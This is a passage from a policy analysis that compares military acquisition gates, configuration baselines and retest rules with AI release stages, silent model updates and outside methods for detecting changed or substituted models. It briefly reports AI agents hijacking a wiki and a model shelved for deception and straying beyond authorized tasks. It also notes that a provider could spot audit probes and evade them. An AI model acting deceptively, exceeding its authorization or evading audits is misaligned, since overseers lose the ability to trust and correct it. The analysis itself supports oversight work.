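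Evolutionary acquisition allows a program to leave out whatever is not ready, but each increment is supposed to be useful when it arrives. The aircraft with the cut-down software didn't meet that standard, because they could do less in combat than the ones before them. The gate existed to decide whether the jet could fight. The parties instead asked whether it could be flown and stored somewhere other than the factory, which may have been a reasonable way to deal with a line of parked aircraft.

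Payment terms made it easier to miss the deadline. GAO found that Lockheed Martin could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of its fee for on-time delivery. In 2024 it delivered 110 aircraft, all late, by an average of 238 days.

The share of time that the F-35 fleet could perform all its missions fell from 38% in fiscal 2021 to 25% in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials attributed part of the latest drop to new jets that could not perform their missions because of software delays. The officials also named scarce parts and corrosion, so how much of the decline was due to software is unknown.

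The simulator is falling behind again, too. The version that matches 30R08 will not be formally accredited for operational testing until fiscal 2027, and the program plans to fund only two more updates after that. A simulator accredited for one increment may not be good evidence about the next, so a program that fields in increments also has to fund test equipment updates for each increment.

### The stages of AI release

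An AI developer usually releases a new model first to its own staff, then to selected partners, then to a wider group of vetted users, and finally to the public. Companies merge or skip some of these stages. Because each stage widens access to a model that already exists, the evidence needed to move to the next is mostly about how the model behaves.

The best-known early case, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, instead used increments of capability, much like military blocks. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It first released a small version with 124 million weights, followed by one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

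In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI explained the last step, releasing the full model. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI considered the added risk small. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but did not think this was good enough to rely on alone.

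This was a well-designed comparison, because it measured what the next step would add to an existing risk. But OpenAI had not said in advance what difference in credibility would be too large. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. Its choice also narrowed in August, when two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full model, after which withholding the original protected much less.

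### Internal use as the first increment

Use by a developer's own staff should be treated as a stage of release. Staff may give the model access to company code and let it run experiments, and, unlike a missile prototype on a test stand, it may help to build its own successor. If the model writes a subtly faulty safety test, the fault can persist in the company's work long after the model has been replaced. A system with internet access can also affect people outside the company before any customer has an account, as with the agents that hijacked a German wiki.

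Internal use is therefore the first increment, and the decision at the gate before it rests on the least evidence, because there are no earlier users to learn from. The developer has only its own tests, perhaps run on versions of the model from before training finished, and whatever testing outsiders can do in the time they get.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment with such a gate in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research (research that makes AI more powerful). The delay is well placed, because an undetected fault could spread through that research into later models.

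But a 14-day wait doesn't specify what the tests must show. If testers run 10,000 tasks a day on the new model, they complete 140,000 in two weeks. That would almost certainly reveal a common fault, but a failure that occurs once in a million tasks would have only about a 13% chance of appearing. The wait would be a stronger gate if the company also stated which tests must be finished by the last day and which results would extend it.

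### Partners and vetted users

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview at the partner stage. In April 2026 it gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. There was good reason for caution, since Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026).

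A stage of this kind has two purposes that call for different evidence. If the developer wants to learn how the public will use the model, security engineers at large organizations are a poor sample. If it wants to give defenders a head start, the relevant evidence is how many flaws they have repaired. Progress on that measure has been slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported a count by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the people who maintain the software, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some maintainers may have made repairs that aren't in the ledger. Even so, if the next stage had begun after a fixed number of months, it would have begun with no recorded fix for most of the known flaws.

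With GPT-5.6 the limit came from outside the company. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell what evidence would have opened the gate sooner or kept it shut, or whether the next company will face the same test. (Whether a government should hold such a power is a matter for the later discussion of who decides.)

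Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users on October 28, 2026, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index of model capability, nine points above its predecessor. The ranking shows that outsiders can measure a model during a limited stage. A high capability score gives customers a reason to want the next stage, but it may equally be a reason for more caution, because a more capable model can do more harm if its safeguards fail. To move to the next stage, a developer would need other results, such as how often vetted users got past the filters and whether the model stayed within the permissions those users gave it.

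### General release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

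Of the 2026 cases, this is the clearest one in which a test result closed a gate. It compares well with the delivery of the TR-3 jets, where the parties lowered the requirement until the product met it. Shelving a model also costs much less than stopping an aircraft line, because the developer has no idle factory and can have a replacement ready within weeks. This should make strict gates easier to keep in AI than in defense, although a company that expects a rival to release first may still find it expensive to hold a model back.

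A single refusal is little evidence of how often developers pass models that should have failed. The department records its milestones and an auditor can demand the documents, so GAO could count the programs that skipped a review. To count AI releases the same way, an auditor would need to know which standard each model had to meet, when the company set it and what the model scored.

Anthropic's current condition for general release is vaguer. In the same November announcement, Amodei said the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. That is the right evidence to use, but the condition doesn't specify how much improvement is enough. The department's 2003 demand for "no significant manufacturing risks" had a similar problem. Two careful officials could agree with either standard, apply it to the same results and reach opposite decisions.

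The table shows the two sequences side by side, with rows matched by position. Sharing a row does not mean that the risks are the same.

| Military gate | Evidence and pass mark | AI gate | Evidence and pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of development | Critical technologies work. GAO's mark is a demonstration in a realistic environment; the 2003 policy asked for a relevant one. | Internal use | The developer's own tests. Anthropic's wait before capabilities research has a length, 14 days, but no stated pass mark. |
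| Initial manufacturing | The design is stable. GAO's mark is 90% of drawings; the 2003 policy required no figure. | Selected partners | For Mythos Preview, flaws found and repaired. No stated pass mark for the share repaired. |
| Low-rate production | The product can be made and is reliable. GAO's marks are a pilot line and a tested prototype; the 2003 policy left "significant" risk undefined. | Vetted users | Behavior with a wider group. For GPT-5.6, the government has not published a pass mark. |
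| Full-rate production | Manufacturing is under control. The 2003 policy required this but set no measure. | General release | Alignment tests and working filters. OpenAI applied a company standard with no public score; Anthropic has not said how much its filters must improve. |

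## Tying an approval to the system that was tested

Even a strict gate does little good if the system in service differs from the one that passed it. Weapons programs deal with this through configuration management: they record exactly what a system consists of and control every change to that record. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers could do the same, but its customers currently have no reliable way to check whether it does.

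### Configuration management

The record is called a baseline. The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022) defines it as an agreed description of a product at a point in time, which then serves as the basis for change. A program builds up three baselines as its design becomes more detailed:

- The functional baseline describes how the whole system must perform and how the program will verify it. For a radar, this might include the distance at which it must detect an aircraft.
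- The allocated baseline divides those requirements among the parts, such as the antenna and the power supply, and records how the parts connect.
- The product baseline describes the design itself, including drawings, materials and software specifications.

Once a baseline is approved, anyone who wants to change it must submit a request. The program manager, usually with a configuration control board, weighs how the change would affect performance, cost and schedule, then records the decision and the reasons.

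The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) is binding, unlike the guidebook, which only gives advice. It requires programs to track every change and keep an audit trail of design decisions and modifications. Once the critical design review is complete, the program manager takes over from the contractor in controlling the more important changes to the product baseline. The department still listed the instruction, with no amendments, in September 2026.

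People also need to be able to tell which configuration they have. Under the Department of Defense's 2001 handbook, *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a contractor gives a part a new number whenever a new version is no longer interchangeable with the old one. A modified unit keeps its serial number, which identifies the individual object, but its part number changes to show the new configuration. Software carries a version identifier in its source code and can usually display it on command. The Department of Defense (2020) has since issued a revised handbook, which programs may use for guidance but cannot cite as a requirement.

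The Physical Configuration Audit ties an approval to a physical object. Auditors compare an item as built with its documentation, and the item must represent the production version that passed operational testing. Once they have resolved any discrepancies, the program fixes the final product baseline, and every later change must be made as a formal engineering change. The audit normally comes before full-rate production.

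None of this works without enforcement, as the Air Force found when it gave its air operations centers an official baseline.

### What a hosted model would need

An auditor can open up a missile, but a customer of a hosted AI model can only send text and get text back. To tie an approval to such a model, the customer would need an identifier that always refers to the same model, a record of the system around the model, and a way to check that the provider is serving what the testers tested.

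The identifier should point to a snapshot, one fixed version of a model. Many providers also offer aliases, names that lead to whichever snapshot the provider currently recommends. Like a serial number without a part number, an alias stays the same when the configuration changes.

The record has to include the instructions, filters, tools and routing as well as the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok with altered instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. An identifier for the weights alone would not have revealed any of these changes.

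Deciding how finely to divide the record takes judgment. The 2001 handbook recommends controlling as few separate items as practical, because each one needs its own reviews, audits and paperwork. But it advises separate control for software, critical functions such as safety, and anything that testers can or must test independently. By those criteria, a safety filter should have its own version number.

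Even a complete record may not help the people who rely on the system. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe three reasons users may be unable to use information about an update: nobody kept it, they cannot access it, or they cannot understand it in the time they have. A doctor treating an emergency may have access to the update notes but no time to read them. Ferrario and Hatherley also warn that disclosing every change would overload users. It would probably be better to keep the full record for auditors and send users a short notice when a change affects how much they should trust the system.

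### The Silent Updates scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published *Silent Updates*, a study of how much of this AI companies make public. A silent update is a change to a deployed AI system that affects its behavior and that the provider does not publicly disclose. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 29 questions. They also assessed seven hosts, such as Amazon's Bedrock service, which run models from several developers.

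One author scored the companies using public documents and ordinary customer access, and linked each score to its evidence. The other author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Where every company scored zero on a question, they searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. The individual answers are more useful than these totals, which are hard to interpret because they combine very different things, such as the notice a company gives before retiring a model and whether its safety tests identify the model tested.

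| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety metrics with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented identifier that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list showing which snapshot each alias currently leads to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match the served model to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |
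| The snapshot that the company's chatbot is running | 0 of 7 |

Most of the companies publish real safety results, but a customer cannot connect those results to the model they are using. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers who connect their own software to the model can choose a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not identify the snapshot that produced the scores.

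Only Anthropic named the snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it partial credit. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that the evaluations used the final released version. However, some scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it does not describe the model that customers get. Customers also have only Anthropic's word that the name still refers to the same model.

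Using a different host adds uncertainty. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models with a default content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Together AI and Groq both serve gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. Together AI discloses the compressed number format in which it runs the weights, but Groq and the other five hosts do not.

The study's main limit is that it covers only public information. A company that logs every change internally and knows exactly which snapshot its testers used would score zero if it published none of this. Defense contractors don't publish their configuration records either, but a program manager can inspect those records and refuse a change, while an ordinary AI customer can do neither. Good internal records would still matter a great deal to a regulator with the power to demand them.

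The scores also depend on a single rater, and nobody has tested whether a second independent rater would agree. Access to Meta's service was restricted for part of the study, which may have lowered its score. The zeros are more reliable than the averages because the authors looked for counterexamples, and a single one would have overturned any zero.

### One name for ten releases

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall traced the name through the company's release notes and found that the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months.

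Suppose a hospital tested deepseek-chat in the first month and wrote that name into its approval. Nineteen months later, the hospital would have been using a series of models it had never tested, but an inspector comparing the name in the approval with the name in the hospital's software would find that they still matched.

DeepSeek had a good reason to keep the name, since doing so let customers' software keep working without changes. It also announced the releases, so they were not silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, and a hospital that read the release notes would have known about them. Treating the name as a description of the model would have been a mistake. The military numbering rule would have required a new number for any release that was not interchangeable with the one before.

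Fixed identifiers are feasible, because one of the seven hosts, Replicate, already has a strong version of them. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the contents of the files that changes if even one digit in them changes. It keeps old versions available under their hashes, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and request the same version later.

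Abraham and Bucknall conclude that such links are usually missing, but that no fundamental technical limitation prevents them. Their conclusion is convincing for identifiers and records. A company could even publish a hash of secret weights, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Abraham and Bucknall also propose triggers for when a change should require disclosure or a new evaluation.

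A hash is a weaker check because the customer cannot compute it from the model's answers and has to trust the host to run the hashed files. It also doesn't cover anything outside those files, such as a filter on another server. To close that gap, someone with access to the servers would have to compare the running system with the tested one, much as auditors do in a Physical Configuration Audit.

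### Detecting changes from outside

Customers and researchers without that access can still check the model's output for signs that the model has changed. Chauvin and colleagues found a very cheap way to do this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some providers let customers see the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record these log probabilities.

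The numbers vary a little even when nobody has changed anything, partly because the servers process requests in batches with other people's. The researchers therefore repeat the request several times and average the results for each token. They then compare two periods by computing

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods. To see whether S is larger than chance would produce, they shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much. If this rarely happens, the model or something around it has probably changed.

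An unrelated letter can reveal a change because further training usually alters all of a model's weights slightly. To test the method, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. The method could detect as little as one step of additional training, although every method they tried had difficulty detecting a lighter form of training that adjusts far fewer numbers. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

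They then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is an address where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes on the 14 endpoints at Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 on the 71 endpoints at Chutes, or 0.8 per endpoint per year. Each change could have come from new weights, new chips or a software upgrade, and the method cannot show which, so some may have been harmless. A customer who detects a change has a reason to test again, but does not yet know that the model is worse.

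Few providers return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 23% of reachable endpoints did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts on which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the mix of answers, then sends those prompts repeatedly. In tests, it was about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

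A related problem is whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, question a model about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it repeats the same answers, including mistakes, and compare its replies with those from a reference copy. The method caught all 155 substitutions in a test where a reseller would have had a financial motive to make them, and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints. Of 28 endpoints audited in the field, seven were inconsistent with the model claimed. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

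Seven out of 28 is a worrying share, but it does not prove that all seven sellers were cheating. The test included only 16 genuine endpoints, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17% (at 95% confidence), which would produce nearly five false alarms among 28.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot specially constructed test questions and send only those to the genuine model. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" would be easy to spot. This risk matters less if the aim is to catch accidental or careless changes, which are probably more common than fraud.

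All these methods compare a model with an earlier version or a supposedly genuine copy. With an open model, an auditor can make that copy by downloading the weights. With a closed model, the earliest version an outsider can use for comparison is usually the one the provider was serving when monitoring began, which may already have differed from the one in the safety report. Safety testers could largely solve this problem by recording the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts during the evaluation and publishing them with the results.

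### Contract terms that restrict testing

Abraham and Bucknall judged that the terms of service of six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, the systematic measurement of a model's performance. Only Cohere's terms mention it directly, prohibiting use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) forbid using their services to build competing products, in language that might be broad enough to cover benchmarking too.

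Cohere also scored highest as a share of the questions that applied to it. So a company can be relatively open about its models and still forbid customers from checking what it has published.

It is unclear how often companies enforce such terms against researchers. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. But a researcher who depends on access to a model for other work may still be unwilling to risk losing it.

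Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. Testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The notice should come after the test, because a provider that knew about the test in advance could direct the tester to the model it wanted tested.

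## Deciding which changes reopen an approval: the military rules

With an exact record of what they approved, officials can tell when a system has changed, but they still have to decide whether the change needs a new approval. For a weapon, they have to decide this separately for each of several approvals. A drone that chooses its own targets needs approval from senior policy officials, a legal review, operational testing, permission to connect to military networks, clearance to fly and a certificate that it can exchange data with other forces. Different offices handle these using different evidence, and each has its own rule for change, so one software update can reopen the legal review without affecting the flight clearance.

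### Operational testing of retrained models

The rules that deal most directly with retraining are for operational testers. They are in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, and covers AI in military systems bought through any acquisition pathway. The manual also covers live fire tests, which measure how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do. Douglas Schmidt, who later co-wrote the account of the F-35's late simulator, approved the manual as head of DOT&E.

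Testers report on whether a weapon works for its users in realistic conditions, and the milestone decision authority relies on their report when deciding whether to approve it. A change to the model can therefore undermine an approval without anyone formally reopening it, if officials keep relying on results for the old model.

Retraining makes this more likely than an ordinary software fix does. Programmers write the logic of conventional software by hand and can usually point to the lines they changed. A trained model takes its logic from patterns in data, and the department acknowledges in the manual that several training runs on the same data may produce different models. A team that repeats its training without intending any change may end up with a model that nobody has tested.

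Under the manual, the program manager makes the first decision about when to retest a fielded system. The manager must draw up a plan for the period after fielding, including "the criteria that will trigger" further operational testing, live fire testing and performance reports. One program might retest after every retraining, and another only when the model's detection rate falls by five percentage points or engineers install a new sensor. The manual sets no minimum, so a manager could comply by choosing criteria that the system will almost never meet. DOT&E has some control over programs on its oversight list, because it reviews their test documents and must approve any exception to the manual.

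Operational testers must state in their plans when, how and how often developers train the models, including any training during the tests. They must also identify the testing, regression testing and validation that go with this training. A plan that describes one test of one model is therefore not enough if developers retrain the model every month. Testers use version records to trace how the inputs and outputs of AI components have changed, and they must relate any change in performance to earlier results.

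Regression testing usually means rerunning a fixed set of cases, which becomes less useful with repetition. If developers learn which pictures their model got wrong, they can train it on similar pictures until it passes, and the score is then poor evidence of how the model handles new situations. The manual's remedy is an independent test set that testers withhold from the developers. This set shares no items with the developers' data, includes conditions missing from the training data, and should grow over time.

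Testers must also consider what happens when engineers compress a model or convert it for another platform, such as a drone's small processor.

Some duties apply even without retraining. The program's test strategy must identify the performance measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. It must also include a plan for spotting changes in the design or environment that may require more tests.

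However, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and generative AI, which includes language models. The department committed to updating the manual once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature, but the published copy lists no amendments. A program that fields a language model must still follow the department's general instructions on operational testing, but not the manual's specific retraining duties.

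The manual's scope is also slightly inconsistent. It excludes the systems best known for producing hallucinations, but still requires test plans to account for them. The glossary defines hallucinations as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

### Senior review of autonomous weapons

For some weapons, a change can mean that the program again needs approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first decision, and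 the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

Many weapons are exempt from senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and several kinds of supervised weapon that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. Commanders need specific approval before they modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption.

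The original directive, from 2012, did not explain when a modified version of an approved weapon had to return for review. Under the 2023 text, a new review is necessary if any of the following differs substantially from what officials approved, and the difference takes the weapon outside the scope of that approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where it will operate
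- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that commanders expect from an enemy

The program must then go through both senior decisions again. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called this "a particularly consequential addition" to the 2012 directive, which was drafted by a group he led.

Only the algorithms are part of the weapon itself. The other items concern how people plan to use it and what an enemy may do. A drone may therefore need a new approval before it moves from open desert to a city, even if nobody has changed its code.

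The directive has no separate rule for changes that come from machine learning. Retraining a model could count as a change to the "system algorithms", a term the directive does not define. Read broadly, the term includes the model's weights, because they determine which objects the weapon attacks. If it is read narrowly to mean only the model's design, new weights in the same design are routine maintenance.

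The narrow reading fits the rest of the directive better. Testers must confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which would be of little use if every reprogramming required two decisions by senior officials. But retraining can change a weapon's behavior more than some redesigns do, and under the narrow reading those officials might never hear about the retraining.

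Separately, once a weapon has completed its initial operational testing, any further change must undergo appropriate tests to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive describes the weapon's behavior in terms of operating states. A drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning, and a "state transition matrix" records which states can lead to which others. If an update adds a state in which the drone lands and waits, DOT&E can direct testers to examine how the drone behaves in that state. If an update lets the drone go straight from searching to attacking, the whole system may need another operational test.

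This scheme suits logic that programmers wrote by hand. A drone with a retrained model may have the same states and transitions as before but attack different targets. The matrix shows that the drone can go from tracking to attacking, but not how often it does so when it is tracking an ambulance.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required a regression test of the software after any change. The 2023 version instead calls for the "best-available" means and methods. Scharre considers this flexibility important because the technology moves so fast, but it also makes the duty harder to enforce. An auditor can easily check whether a program ran a regression test, but it is harder to show that a better method was available.

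In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. If the department met the deadline, the clauses on modified weapons may have been reworded.

### Legal review of modifications

Under the 2023 directive, the military services must obtain a legal review of any intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The equivalent clause in the 2012 version did not mention modification. Reviewers consider all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

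The clause has no qualifier like "substantially", so lawyers should review even changes that would never reach the senior officials. It also covers the semi-autonomous weapons that are exempt from senior review. But the directive refers to other departmental directives for the procedure and does not define "modification", so a service could argue that retraining is maintenance rather than modification.

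Lawyers also depend on testers. A lawyer can read a change to a written rule, such as a list of permitted targets, and judge whether it is lawful, but nobody can judge whether a retrained model is lawful by reading several million new weights. The lawyer needs to know how often the model mistakes a protected vehicle for a target, so tests that include protected vehicles have to come before the legal review.

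### Security authorization

Before a system runs on a military network, an authorizing official must accept the risk that an attacker could exploit it. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out the procedure for granting this approval, called an authority to operate. In the conventional form, the official signs for a fixed period, usually up to three years, and reviews the system again when that period ends or earlier after a significant change. The review covers security controls, such as who can log in and how quickly administrators repair known flaws.

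Approval is too slow for software that changes every week. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2025, when the department was planning a faster process, that approval took months or years. Delay also weakens security, because a known flaw stays in the software while officials review the repair. The software pathway therefore allows urgent security fixes between scheduled releases, according to DAU.

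The department's longer-term answer is continuous authorization, in which the official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and individual releases then need no new signature. The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* presents this as a way to deliver software faster while improving security. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024), the Army's chief information officer grants continuous authorization. Its main components are an existing ordinary authorization, certified development platforms and pipelines, release management and continuous monitoring.

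Suppose a developer changes a mapping program. An automated pipeline builds the new version, scans it for known flaws, tests it, and blocks the release if a result falls below a set threshold. If the version passes, soldiers may be using it that afternoon. Monitoring continues, and a bad result can lead officials to get involved again. The approval now covers the process that produces versions, whereas under configuration management it covers one version.

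The Department of War has since extended this approach. In September 2025 it announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, whose five phases run from design to operations and rely more on automation and constant monitoring than on periodic paperwork. In its September 2026 software instruction, it told components to treat testing and security scanning as "continuous activities, not final gates". Authorizing officials must accept standard evidence from approved platforms instead of repeating the assessment. Operational testers must accept validated automated results if they are realistic enough.

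Some checks remain outside the pipeline. Software teams must plan for periodic cyber tests by independent government testers. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions, as Harper reported.

Continuous authorization makes sense for security flaws because scanners can detect many of them. It offers much less assurance about how a model behaves. A scanner may confirm that a weights file came from the right source and contains no known malicious code, but it will not show that the model has begun to confuse buses with troop carriers.

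### Airworthiness and joint interoperability

Each military service has an authority that certifies aircraft, including drones, as airworthy. The certificate covers a specific configuration flown within set limits. A modification that could affect safe flight reopens it, and engineers then examine the affected areas, such as structure, flight controls or software. A permanent clearance to fly normally lasts until the configuration changes, while a temporary one, such as for a series of test flights, may have an end date.

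Joint interoperability is a system's ability to exchange usable data with other military services. The Joint Interoperability Test Command certifies it after testing the system's connections with other systems. The certificates have typically lapsed after a change that affects interoperability, or after three or four years without such a change.

Most updates to a model do not reopen either approval, because each approval covers only one aspect of the system. The table compares these two approvals with the others.

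| Approval | What reopens it | Who decides | What they examine again | Fixed expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | The program's own criteria, or any change after initial testing | Program manager sets the criteria; DOT&E oversees listed programs | Performance in realistic use; critical safety features | None in Manual 5000.101 |
| Senior review | A substantial change outside the approved scope | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, at each of two decisions | The full case, before development and before fielding | None |
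| Legal review | An intended modification | The service's legal reviewers | Consistency with domestic and international law | None in the directive |
| Conventional security authorization | A significant change or the end of the term | Authorizing official | Security controls | Usually up to three years |
| Continuous security authorization | A failed threshold or a bad monitoring result | In the Army, the chief information officer grants it | Each release, automatically, with periodic independent tests | Depends on continued monitoring |
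| Airworthiness | A change that could affect safe flight | The service's airworthiness authority | The affected parts of the aircraft | Usually only for temporary clearances |
| Joint interoperability | A change that affects data exchange, or the end of the term | Joint Interoperability Test Command | Connections with other systems | Typically three or four years |

### Events, elapsed time and observed performance

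These rules use three kinds of trigger. An event trigger reopens an approval when somebody has changed the system or plans to use it differently. A time trigger reopens it after a set period. A performance trigger reopens it when monitoring shows that the system is behaving worse, whether or not anyone has changed it.

The senior review, the legal review and the airworthiness certificate rely almost entirely on event triggers. Officials can therefore act before a change takes effect and avoid unnecessary work while the system stays the same. But the people who make a change have to report it and judge its importance correctly. Event triggers can also miss drift. If an enemy repaints its tanks, a model's accuracy may collapse even though its configuration record is still correct. The new paint would count as a countermeasure under the directive, but only after somebody had noticed its effect.

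Conventional security authorizations and interoperability certificates must also be renewed after a fixed term. This requirement is hard to evade because nobody has to judge whether a change was significant, but it is slow. If a harmful change is equally likely to arrive at any point in a three-year term, it will remain for an average of 18 months before renewal. A developer that retrains a model monthly would produce 36 versions in that term.

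Performance triggers are central to continuous authorization and also appear in the rules for AI weapons. Manual 5000.101 requires testers to support the evaluation of changes caused by drift as well as by deliberate updates. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, senior officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data inputs and use.

Such monitoring responds most directly to what users care about, but it works only if someone can measure those things. A network monitor can count intrusion attempts as they occur, but a unit that destroys a vehicle twenty kilometers away may never find out what the vehicle was, and so may be unable to calculate how often the model is wrong.

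For a model that changes often, a time trigger is useful in case the other two triggers fail. A yearly operational test on withheld data could catch changes that developers thought minor and errors that nobody noticed in the field. A program manager could include such an interval in the criteria that Manual 5000.101 requires, but the manual does not make one mandatory.

### A retrained target-recognition model on a drone

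An invented case shows how differently the rules can treat one update. Suppose senior officials have approved a drone that finds and attacks rocket launchers in the desert without asking an operator to confirm each target. In service, it sometimes mistakes irrigation machinery for a launcher. The contractor adds 5,000 labeled pictures of farm equipment to the training data and retrains the model. Retraining slightly changes almost every weight but leaves the model's design, the airframe, the camera and the radio the same.

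The operational testers are probably the first to be involved. The model learned from labeled examples, so Manual 5000.101 applies. If the program's criteria include any retraining of the target-recognition model, the testers rerun the earlier tests and add cases from their withheld data. Suppose they find the following:

| Test pictures | Old model marks as targets | Retrained model marks as targets |
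|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of farm machinery | 60 | 15 |
| 50 of ambulances | 1 | 4 |

The contractor has fixed the fault it targeted, and overall accuracy has improved, but the retrained model may have become more dangerous to ambulances. Chance could easily produce a difference of one against four in such a small sample, so the testers need many more ambulance pictures before they can clear or reject the model. A test that covered only farm machinery would not have revealed this possible problem.

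If the program's criteria covered only new sensors and new missions, they would not require this test. The directive would still require appropriate testing of any change to the weapon, but officials would have to agree on what testing was appropriate for an update the contractor regarded as a small correction.

The senior officials would probably not review the update. The drone has the same missions, environment and targets, and on the narrow reading it also has the same algorithms. They would review the drone again if the contractor had trained the model to attack supply trucks, or if commanders wanted to use the drone in a forest. If an operator chose every target, the drone would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review both before and after the update.

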